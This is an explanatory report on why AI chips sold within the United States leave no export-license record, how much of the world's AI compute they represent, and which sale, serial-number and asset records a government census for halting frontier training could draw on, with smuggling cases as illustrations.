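# Counting AI Chips Sold Inside the United States Without an Export License

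## Why a chip sold inside the United States leaves no export license

An AI chip is a data-center processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The best-known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. Companies install these chips by the thousand, and the number a company has strongly affects how large a model it can train. Anyone who wanted to halt frontier training, meaning the training of the largest and most capable models, would therefore want to know where the chips are. The US government keeps detailed records on chips that leave the country under an export license, which is a permit to send a controlled item to a foreign destination, end user or end use. It keeps no such records on chips that companies buy and run inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is located.

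Chip counts can mislead because chips differ so much in power. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold but over 66% of the computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Researchers therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so 100,000 TPUv7s equal roughly 230,000 H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so two sites with the same H100e total can still differ in memory, networking and how close they get to that peak.

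Hyperscalers are the largest data-center companies (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. Because chips are so often rented, a chip's owner, operator and user can be different parties. The owner holds title to the chip, the operator runs the site, and the user runs work on the chip. For example, a leasing company might own a rack that a neocloud operates and an AI developer uses.

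### One chip, from Taiwan to Texas

An Nvidia chip bound for an American cloud company's data center in Texas begins as a processor made in Taiwan by TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

US export law already applies at this point, although the chip has never entered the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology, software or equipment. Under the advanced computing version of this rule, in BIS's *Part 734*, a foreign-made AI chip of this sort is subject to the EAR wherever it is going. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing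 Integrated Circuits* (2025), when chip plants and packaging firms ship certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that these are controlled data-center chips unless the firms can show otherwise.

A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, people may proceed without one unless the regulations affirmatively require it. For a foreign-made chip leaving Taiwan, that depends mainly on the destination. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists the destinations that now trigger a license requirement for AI chips as three country groups, one of which includes China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United States is not on the list, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Texas needs no US export license, and the record created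 at the American border is a customs import entry.

A server maker, which builds chips into servers or racks, often stands between the chip designer and the final owner. Suppose one with a plant in California buys the chip and mounts it in a rack with others. When it sells the rack to the cloud company and trucks it to Texas, the chip has been sold twice without crossing a border.

The EAR's licensing rules for goods turn on three kinds of event, and Part 734 defines each of them:

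- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user within the same *foreign* country.

A resale from California to Texas is not an "in-country transfer" as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the term, despite the name. Moving chips to Puerto Rico or another US territory is not an export either. The newest controls, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and they require reporting on certain shipments abroad.

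The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has jurisdiction over the rack while it sits in Texas, because Part 734 places all items in the United States under the EAR. But no rule requires a license to sell the chip there, even to a buyer on the Entity List, which names parties to whom exporters may not ship specified goods without a license. BIS tells sellers that it does not prohibit selling commodities to listed persons "if those persons are in the United States."

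When servers are assembled in Mexico, whether a chip creates an American export record depends on its route. A chip that flies from Taiwan to Mexico and then travels to Texas inside a rack only enters the United States, so it creates none. But if the seller first lands the chip at a US warehouse and then sends it south for assembly, the trip to Mexico is an export. It needs no license, since Mexico is not among the listed destinations, but the exporter normally has to file a declaration. *§ 30.6 Electronic Export Information data elements*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines the country of destination as the one where the goods will be consumed, stored or further processed, so the exporter would enter Mexico. The chip would be back in Texas some weeks later, but an analyst who had subtracted declared exports from the American stock would have left it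 out of the count.

### What a license application contains

If the finished rack goes instead to a Malaysian company's data center near Kuala Lumpur, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a license. The form instructions, in eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, require the names and street addresses of the applicant, the purchaser, any intermediary that handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee and, if different, the end user. The ultimate consignee must be the party that will actually receive the goods, not a bank or freight forwarder. Applicants must also describe the end use in detail, and BIS does not accept "research" as an answer. For the goods, they enter the control classification, model number, manufacturer, quantity, unit price, total price and a technical description.

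An export license application is a better record of a planned shipment than of the chips actually shipped. Applicants file before anything moves, and an exporter may ship less than the license allows. Applicants also state the quantity in whatever unit the trade commonly uses, which for AI hardware could be a server or a rack containing many chips. The form has no field for serial numbers.

A seller in California does not need permission from BIS for a domestic sale, so it never files the license application that would have recorded the buyer's address, the price and the intended use.

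### Exports that need no license

Many chips lawfully leave the United States without a license, but they are still recorded in an export declaration, formally called Electronic Export Information, which exporters file through a government computer system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 758* requires a declaration for every export that requires a license application, whatever its value. It also requires one for other goods, with some exemptions, when the value under a single commodity code exceeds $2,500. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at release, so a single chip exceeds that threshold.

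When a rack is shipped from Texas to a German company for its own use in Germany, the exporter files a declaration with a code meaning that no license is required. The declaration also gives the exporter's name, the address the goods shipped from, the foreign recipient's name and address, the destination, the export date, a ten-digit commodity code, a description, the quantity and the value. Some AI hardware falls within broader control categories, and exporters must begin the description of that hardware with ".z" so that officials can distinguish it from ordinary electronics. Part 758 requires serial numbers for certain temporary exports of firearms but not for AI chips, so the declarations cannot be used to track an individual chip from one holder to the next.

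Declarations have other weaknesses for counting chips. If the exporter sells to a foreign distributor and does not know the end user, the declaration lists the distributor as the ultimate consignee. Exporters report quantity in the commodity code's unit, so a server with eight chips may count as one. The filings are also confidential under eCFR's *Subpart G—General Administrative Provisions*, so most outside researchers cannot see records of individual shipments.

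Nor does a declaration line up perfectly with leaving the country. Shipments to Canada are generally exempt, according to the University of Rochester's *Automated Export System (AES) / Electronic Export Information (EEI)*, a compliance guide, although the shipper still has to note the export authority on the carrier's loading document. Most shipments between the mainland and Puerto Rico do require a filing, even though they are not exports under the EAR. These are edge cases, and the ordinary pattern looks like this:

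| Transaction | Export license | Export declaration | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed export | Yes | Yes | Rack from Texas to a Malaysian company in Malaysia |
| Export that needs no license | No | Usually | Rack from Texas to a German company in Germany |
| Domestic sale | No | No | Rack from California to a cloud company in Texas |

The lack of an export license record is therefore poor evidence that a chip stayed in the country. The German shipment would not appear in the license records either.

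### When export law does reach a domestic sale

The main exception is the last of the ten general prohibitions in Part 736, which bars anyone from selling an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation is about to occur or is intended. A server maker that sells racks in Texas, knowing that the buyer means to send them to China without the required license, breaks the law by making the Texas sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists this conduct as a separate violation. Selling to a buyer who plans to export with the proper authorization does not break this rule.

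The prohibition gives sellers a reason to ask questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a buyer's evasiveness about whether a product is for domestic use or export as a warning sign. But while sellers can be liable for violating the prohibition, it doesn't require them to file anything with BIS, whether that is the buyer's answers or a record of a sale to an honest domestic customer.

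BIS can also issue denial orders, which take away a person's export privileges and, according to Part 736, can bar some transfers inside the United States. These orders apply to named people and companies, so they are little help in counting chip sales overall.

A chip sold inside the United States may be exported later, for example when an owner sells its older racks abroad after several years in Texas. Whoever ships the racks becomes the exporter, and whether a license is necessary depends on the rules in force for that destination on that day. If a foreign company buys the racks while it is present in the United States and then exports them, the export declaration lists that company as the U.S. principal party in interest. In either case, the government first learns of the chips from export paperwork as they leave. A license application reveals little about their years in the country because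 it has no field for when or from whom the exporter bought them.

### What a halt census would need

A halt census is a count of AI chips detailed enough for a government to apply a halt on frontier training and check that companies obey it. It needs seven fields: chip type, number, owner, operator, address, date and status.

The type and number of chips give their computing power, using the H100e conversion. The owner can sell or move the chips. The operator can switch them off, let inspectors in and look up which customers rent them. An address lets an inspector check the entry by visiting the building and counting the chips. The date matters because stocks grow and because a rack that moves can be counted twice in lists from different months. Status separates the installed stock, which is in place and usable, from chips in transit, in storage or out of service, which can't train anything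 now but might later.

The count deliberately omits each chip's user. Users of rented hardware can change from one hour to the next, so an entry naming them would be out of date almost immediately. A halt on training does depend on what users are doing, but that requires continuing oversight of operators in addition to a count of machines.

Export paperwork meets this standard only in part, even where it exists:

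| Census field | License application | Export declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Model number and manufacturer | Commodity code and description |
| Number | Planned quantity, perhaps in racks or servers | Shipped quantity, perhaps in servers |
| Owner | Purchaser, at the time of application | Foreign recipient, who may be a distributor |
| Operator | End user, if that company also runs the site | No separate field |
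| Address | Street addresses of the parties | Starting point of the goods and recipient's address |
| Date | Date of application | Date of export |
| Status | None | None |

The address row may not show where the chips are, because a company's street address may be its head office, with the racks hundreds of miles away. For a domestic sale, both columns would be blank, and all seven fields would have to come from records kept for another purpose or from a new legal duty to report.

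## How much of the world's AI compute these sales account for

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share of sales through September 2026 is roughly 30 million H100e, none of which needed an export license. License files could describe at most about 18% of the world total, and probably much less. The 72% estimate could be off by several percentage points, and the 18% by more.

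### The world total

Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei once they are delivered and ready to install, even if they are not yet running. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. The full delay may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker well before the cloud company receives the chips.

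Companies had sold an estimated 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. They had sold 16 million by September 2025, and the makers in Voronoi's data graphic *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* sold about 4.5 million more in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would have sold another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September, growth from 16 million would give about the same total.

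The true total could be lower. Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing growth, though they are not statistically significant. If quarterly sales had stayed flat after 2025, the total would be about 34 million. But at least Google's chips kept growing, as Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025.

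The underlying estimates are also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median, and its Amazon figures are the least certain. Epoch AI leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips, though retirements probably matter little because most of the stock was shipped in the last two years.

### Where the chips are

People quote several figures for who has the world's AI compute. The figures measure different things:

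| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% is in the US, about 10% in China | 2022 to 2026 | Compute by destination | Worldwide, from customs and production data |
| 78% went to the US | First half of 2026 | New compute only | Same data |
| About 75% is in the US, 15% in China | May 2025 | Performance of known GPU clusters | 10% to 20% of world performance |
| Five US hyperscalers own 71% | End of 2025 | Compute by owner | Chips from five designers |
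| Chinese companies own just over 5% | End of 2025 | Compute by owner | Excludes smuggled chips |
| Five developers use about 38% | December 2025 | Compute by user | Share of an estimated 16 million H100e in operation |

Epoch AI was able to trace the 72% through customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The 78% comes from *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same study. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18% by number but about 10% by computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. Counting chips without converting them to H100e would therefore make China's share look almost twice as large.

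The 72% and 78% figures are consistent only if a smaller share of the older chips went to the United States. If companies had sold 33 million H100e by mid-2026, including 13 million that year, and the United States received 72% of the total and 78% of the new chips, then it received only about 68% of the older 20 million. Yet an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the country's share of frontier AI capacity at about 75% at the end of 2025. The two estimates may define the stock differently, but the seven-point gap is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

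The GPU cluster dataset provides only weak confirmation of the import-based estimate. It lists individual installations with their owner, location, chip type and status, and in May 2025 Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the total performance was in the United States. That share matches the import-based estimate, but the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief that relays Epoch AI's documentation. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The true American share could be higher or lower than three quarters, since counting unlisted Chinese clusters would reduce it and counting unlisted American ones would increase it.

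That leaves about 18% of the world's compute outside both countries. Europe has about 5%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project. The other 13% is elsewhere, including at large sites in Malaysia, and these sources don't break it down by country.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four had bought most of their compute from Nvidia.

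It is tempting to read the 71% as confirming the 72%, but the closeness is a coincidence. The hyperscalers have data centers abroad, and other companies have chips in the United States. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hyperscalers keep 15% of their compute abroad. Out of 100 units of world compute, the split would be roughly this:

| Owner | In the US | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
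| Five hyperscalers | 60 | 11 | 71 |
| Everyone else | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The hyperscalers could hold anywhere from 43 to 71 units in the United States without changing either headline figure. The figures also have different dates, since the ownership estimate stops at the end of 2025. For a halt census, a government with complete lists from all five companies would still have to find everyone else's chips in the United States and remove the hyperscalers' chips abroad from the domestic count.

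The share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies own also differs from the share located in China. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures relayed in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is just under 6% of the world total of 20 million, while the import-based estimate puts about 10% of world compute in China. Smuggled chips could explain most of the gap, since adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would raise the Chinese share to about 9%. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

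### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with enormous fleets but get only part of them. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimates for December 2025 cover research, training and inference, which means running finished models for users:

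| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its electrical capacity over time. That capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to H100e using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of chip models. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and other work.

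The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of world compute if 16 million H100e were operating, or 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI judges that the five probably had less than half of world compute. The total excludes chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add as much as another 5% of world compute.

### How much license files could describe

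The share of world compute that license files could describe follows by subtraction. Start with 100 units of compute and take away everything that would not have needed a license:

| Removed | Units | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States | 72 | 28 |
| Chinese-made chips | 3 | 25 |
| Nvidia's China models, exported before they needed a license | 2 | 23 |
| Chips in Europe | 5 | 18 |

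The first step assumes that no chip now in the United States arrived under an export license. This should be nearly true for the reasons in the previous section, though a few chips may have gone abroad under license and come back.

Huawei sold 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the makers' combined sales. Its share was about 5% in early 2024, according to the quarterly table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's sales data, so the true share for all Chinese makers is somewhat higher. The calculation also assumes that Chinese-made chips stay in China.

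Nvidia's China models were the A800, H800 and H20, weaker versions of its chips designed to comply with the export rules of the time. According to Epoch AI, they made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while it could legally export them, from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. They provided far less computing power than their share of sales suggests. In the second quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 224,000 H20s, equivalent to only 33,000 H100s. Sales of all three models through the end of 2024 total about 300,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Rounding up to 2 units allows for the H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025.

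The European step assumes that no chip sent to Europe needed an export license, as with the rack bound for Germany in the earlier example. It also relies on the scenario project's round figure of 5%.

Of the 18 units left, 5 are in China and 13 are elsewhere. The 18 units are an upper bound on what export licenses could cover, because many of the 13 went to countries such as Japan and Canada, where no license is needed. Where one is needed, licenses exist only for shipments made after the requirement took effect. Smuggled chips would account for about 3 of China's 5 units, and an honestly obtained license for China would not cover them.

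Changing one assumption at a time moves the bound as follows:

| Changed assumption | Upper bound, in units |
|---|---|
| No change | 18 |
| 68 units are in the US | 22 |
| 78 units are in the US, as with new chips in early 2026 | 12 |
| China made 5 units | 16 |
| Half of the 13 units outside the US, China and Europe needed no license | About 12 |
| All of those 13 units needed no license | 5 |
| Every export of a foreign-designed chip needed a license | 25 |

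The last row unrealistically includes the European chips and Nvidia's China models among licensed chips, yet three quarters of the world's compute still falls outside the license files. How the 13 units are counted matters most, and breaking them down by country and shipment date would narrow the range more than a better estimate of China's own production would.

Licensed sales to China could raise the share. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so if all of these chips were licensed, they would equal about 1.4% of the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026. That is large for a single stockpile but small compared with the domestic American total.

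### Whether most frontier compute is in the United States

For the largest sites, the evidence is strong. In late November 2026 the five AI data centers with the most computing power were all American, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
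| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.9 million H100e, or nearly 12% of the estimated 42 million. Epoch AI also places earlier record holders since August 2024 in the United States, such as Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, and Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which works out to about 100,000 H100e.

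The site database is incomplete. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, and by late November it had grown to 99 sites. Researchers build it partly from satellite images and permits, and Chinese sites could be harder to find or identify. But if China has 10% of the world's AI compute, a hidden Chinese site as large as Colossus 2 would need about a third of the country's total. That is possible, though it would leave much less for other Chinese companies.

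The case is weaker for the rest of the frontier developers' compute, because Epoch AI's user estimates do not give locations. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at New Carlisle, and the two Colossus sites had about 550,000. These known American chips make up only 17% of the 6.1 million H100e the five developers used. Most of the rest is probably also in the United States, because the developers' main cloud suppliers have built their largest sites there. But a company can rent computing power on another continent, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster dataset, warns that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

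The reverse claim, that most American compute is frontier compute, has much less support. If 72% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 was in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. Even if all their chips were there, the five developers would have been using just over half of that. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers and uses such as recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes some use of its own Gemini models. Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025, before the company shifted toward frontier work.

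The developers also don't spend all their compute on training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. If the other four developers had the same split, the five together used about 3 million H100e for research and training, or a fifth of the compute in operation worldwide. Final training runs used even less. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments.

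A count limited to known training sites would be much smaller than a count of all American AI chips, but it would go out of date quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from a rival developer. Chips now used for cloud customers or for selecting advertisements could be rented to AI developers in the same way, so a halt census would have to include them.

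## What sellers and server makers record about each sale

Companies that sell AI chips inside the United States keep detailed records because they have to bill customers, deliver goods and honor warranties. A halt census could use these records to determine the type and number of chips in each sale, the first buyer and the date. The records are much less useful for determining where a chip is now, who operates it and whether it is running. No single company has all of the records, and because they are private, a government would need legal authority to collect them.

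### The documents behind a sale

The Texas rack from the earlier example has two sets of paperwork, one for Nvidia's sale of the chips to the server maker and one for the server maker's sale of the finished rack to the cloud company.

The records of a sale begin with a purchase order, in which the buyer commits to a product, a quantity and a price. A binding purchase order is the evidence for most of Nvidia's sales, according to *Revenue Recognition*, an older statement of the company's accounting policy. If chips are scarce, the seller then sets an allocation, which is how many each customer will get and when. The seller bills the buyer with an invoice and sends a delivery note with the goods. Because expensive hardware breaks, the server maker also records serial numbers to track which parts went into which machine, and the customer may register the rack for a warranty or pay for a support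 contract.

The contents vary by company and contract, but the documents usually include the following:

| Document | Who has it | What it could tell a census |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer and seller | Chip type, number ordered, buyer |
| Allocation | Seller | Number promised, planned delivery date |
| Invoice | Buyer and seller | Chip type, number billed, buyer, date |
| Delivery note | Seller, carrier and recipient | Number shipped, delivery address, date |
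| Serial-number list | Chip designer and server maker | Which chips are in which rack |
| Warranty registration | Company that gives the warranty | Customer, start date, sometimes the site |
| Support contract | Company that services the rack | Site address, contact at the operator, repair history |

Orders are the earliest documents in a sale and the least reliable for counting chips. In January 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Epoch AI notes that customers canceled or delayed at least some of these orders because the racks had heating problems. Payment dates also don't reliably show when chips were delivered. Customers paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on July 26, 2026, but some large buyers have up to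 a year after delivery to pay.

A delivery note is better evidence of where chips went, although the address may be a warehouse or an installation contractor's workshop. A support contract is likely to have a more current address, since a technician has to know where the rack is. But large cloud companies may do their own repairs, and the server maker may then have only the original delivery address.

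Warranty claims can show who has a chip years after the sale, but only for chips that fail. Nvidia used $401 million of the money it had set aside for returns and warranties in the quarter to July 2026. When a company replaces a faulty chip for free, the replacement adds a new serial number without a new sale, so a census based on serial numbers has to remove the old one.

### The break at the server maker

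Nvidia calls companies that buy from it "direct customers" and companies that buy its products through them "indirect customers." Direct customers include server makers, distributors, and some cloud companies and AI developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's two biggest buyers at the time were unnamed direct customers that might not be the chips' final users.

Most Nvidia servers seem to reach their owners through another company. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue came from H100 servers it packaged itself. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. Nvidia's invoice for those chips lists the server maker, and the final owner's name is on the server maker's invoice.

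Nvidia's reported sales by country have the same gap, because the company assigns revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue. If a Taiwanese server maker bought chips for a data center in Texas, that sale would be part of the $27.0 billion. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

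Nvidia has some idea of who the final owners are. It attributed $48.7 billion of that quarter's revenue, or 55% of its data center sales, to hyperscale customers. Epoch AI thinks such figures include chips that reach these customers through server makers, and that Nvidia is probably estimating how many of those chips will eventually arrive. These figures are good enough to divide sales among broad groups of customers, but a census needs the number of chips each company received.

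Serial numbers could close the gap. Suppose Nvidia sells 7,200 chips to a server maker, which builds them into 100 racks of 72. The server maker sells 60 racks to a cloud company and 30 to a leasing company, and keeps 10 in its warehouse. Nvidia's books show 7,200 chips sold and the server maker's show 6,480. Adding the two would give 13,680, almost twice the real number. Matching the serial numbers would assign the chips correctly:

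| Holder | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 60 | 4,320 |
| Leasing company | 30 | 2,160 |
| Server maker | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 7,200 |

This works only if the server maker recorded which chips went into each rack. If the server maker sold to the cloud company through a distributor, the census would also need the distributor's records. Without them, the chips would appear to belong to the distributor.

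Three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, so a government that obtained the books of Nvidia and a few large server makers could probably trace a large share of the chips. Tracing the rest would take more work per chip, because smaller distributors and resellers each handle fewer of them.

### From sale to installation

Nvidia may record a sale well before the cloud company receives the chips, and installing them takes more time. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not account for the time chips spend at the server maker.

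These delays matter more because sales are growing quickly. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Based on the growth estimate in the previous section, all companies combined sold about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. With a delay of one quarter, about a fifth of the 42 million H100e sold by the end of September would not yet have been running. With a delay of five weeks, the share would be under a tenth.

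Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 852,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025 but was running only 781,000. The other 8% was waiting for data centers to get power. A census based only on purchases would overstate the computing power CoreWeave could use for training at that time, while one based only on running chips would miss hardware that might be ready within weeks.

Unsold inventory is a separate stock, because chips that Nvidia still holds do not appear in any sale record. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21.4 billion in late January 2026, and $31.6 billion six months later. Most of that was not finished products:

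| Type of inventory | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion |

Total inventory rose by almost half while finished goods fell, so the increase does not indicate a growing stock of unsold AI chips. However, inventory looks small next to sales because companies value it at cost. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, finished goods that cost $6.9 billion would sell for about $27 billion, or almost four weeks of revenue at that quarter's rate. Some of these goods are gaming and networking hardware, and the accounts do not show where they are. A census would need Nvidia's warehouse records to identify the AI chips and separate those in the United States from those in Asia.

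### Chips that companies design for themselves

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, outside the open market. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Amazon does more of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it owns, but it also uses the outside design firms Marvell and Alchip for its Trainium chips.

The remaining records at Google and Amazon are orders to suppliers, suppliers' invoices and an internal asset register, the list of equipment a company keeps for accounting and maintenance. The register could be the best single source for a census. Both companies mostly run the chips they own, and their staff need to know where each machine is and whether it works, so a complete register could fill all seven census fields. For an Nvidia chip, the same information may be spread over three or four companies.

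The register's weakness is that it belongs to a company that a halt would restrict, but suppliers' records would provide a check on it. If Broadcom's invoices showed a million TPUs and Google's register listed 900,000, Google would have to account for the other 100,000. This would check only the number of chips, because Broadcom's records could not show whether Google had installed them in Iowa or Finland.

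Outsiders don't have the sellers' or server makers' records, so they estimate the number of chips from spending. An estimate by You et al. puts Google's 2025 spending on TPUs at about $12 billion, based on Broadcom's revenue and Google's likely share of it. They then divide the spending by an estimated price, which for the TPUv7 is between $9,800 and $14,700. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 68,000 and 102,000 chips, a range that Broadcom's invoices would narrow to a single number.

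For Amazon, You and colleagues base their estimate on two large sites that the company built for Anthropic. The sites had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, which the researchers think was roughly half of all the Trainium2s Amazon had deployed. That gives a total of 2 to 3 million. The million-chip range is large, even though each chip counts as only two-thirds of an H100, and Amazon could presumably find the actual number in its own register.

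Sales to outside customers make TPUs harder to count. Epoch AI has so far attributed every TPU to Google, but in April 2026 it said it would revisit this because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. Google's register would not cover TPUs that Anthropic owns, so a census would need Broadcom's invoices to separate the two companies' purchases and Anthropic's records to find the chips. If another company runs the data center, the census would also need that company's records. Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google, and those would still belong in Google's register.

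### Where sale records stopped matching the chips

The best-documented failures of sale records involve exports to China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a California server maker, and two other people with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia GPUs. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that workers assembled the servers in the United States and that the defendants allegedly sent them through Taiwan to another company for repackaging and shipment to China. Fortune (2026) describes the company, without naming it, as Southeast Asian. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. Two of its board members led an internal investigation, according to *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (Gerut, 2026).

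The alleged scheme also got past physical inspections. Prosecutors say the conspirators put non-working replicas in the Southeast Asian company's warehouses so that compliance staff would believe the real servers were still there. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers while preparing the replicas for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. An inspector who only compared the stickers with an invoice could have missed the substitution.

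Other checks would have been harder to evade. The replicas did not work, so switching them on would have exposed them. Prosecutors also say that the company could not have stored or used as many servers as it was buying, so comparing its purchases with the size of its data centers might have raised suspicion earlier.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, began with a comparison of its chip imports and its equipment on site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. More than a third of the chips were therefore unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

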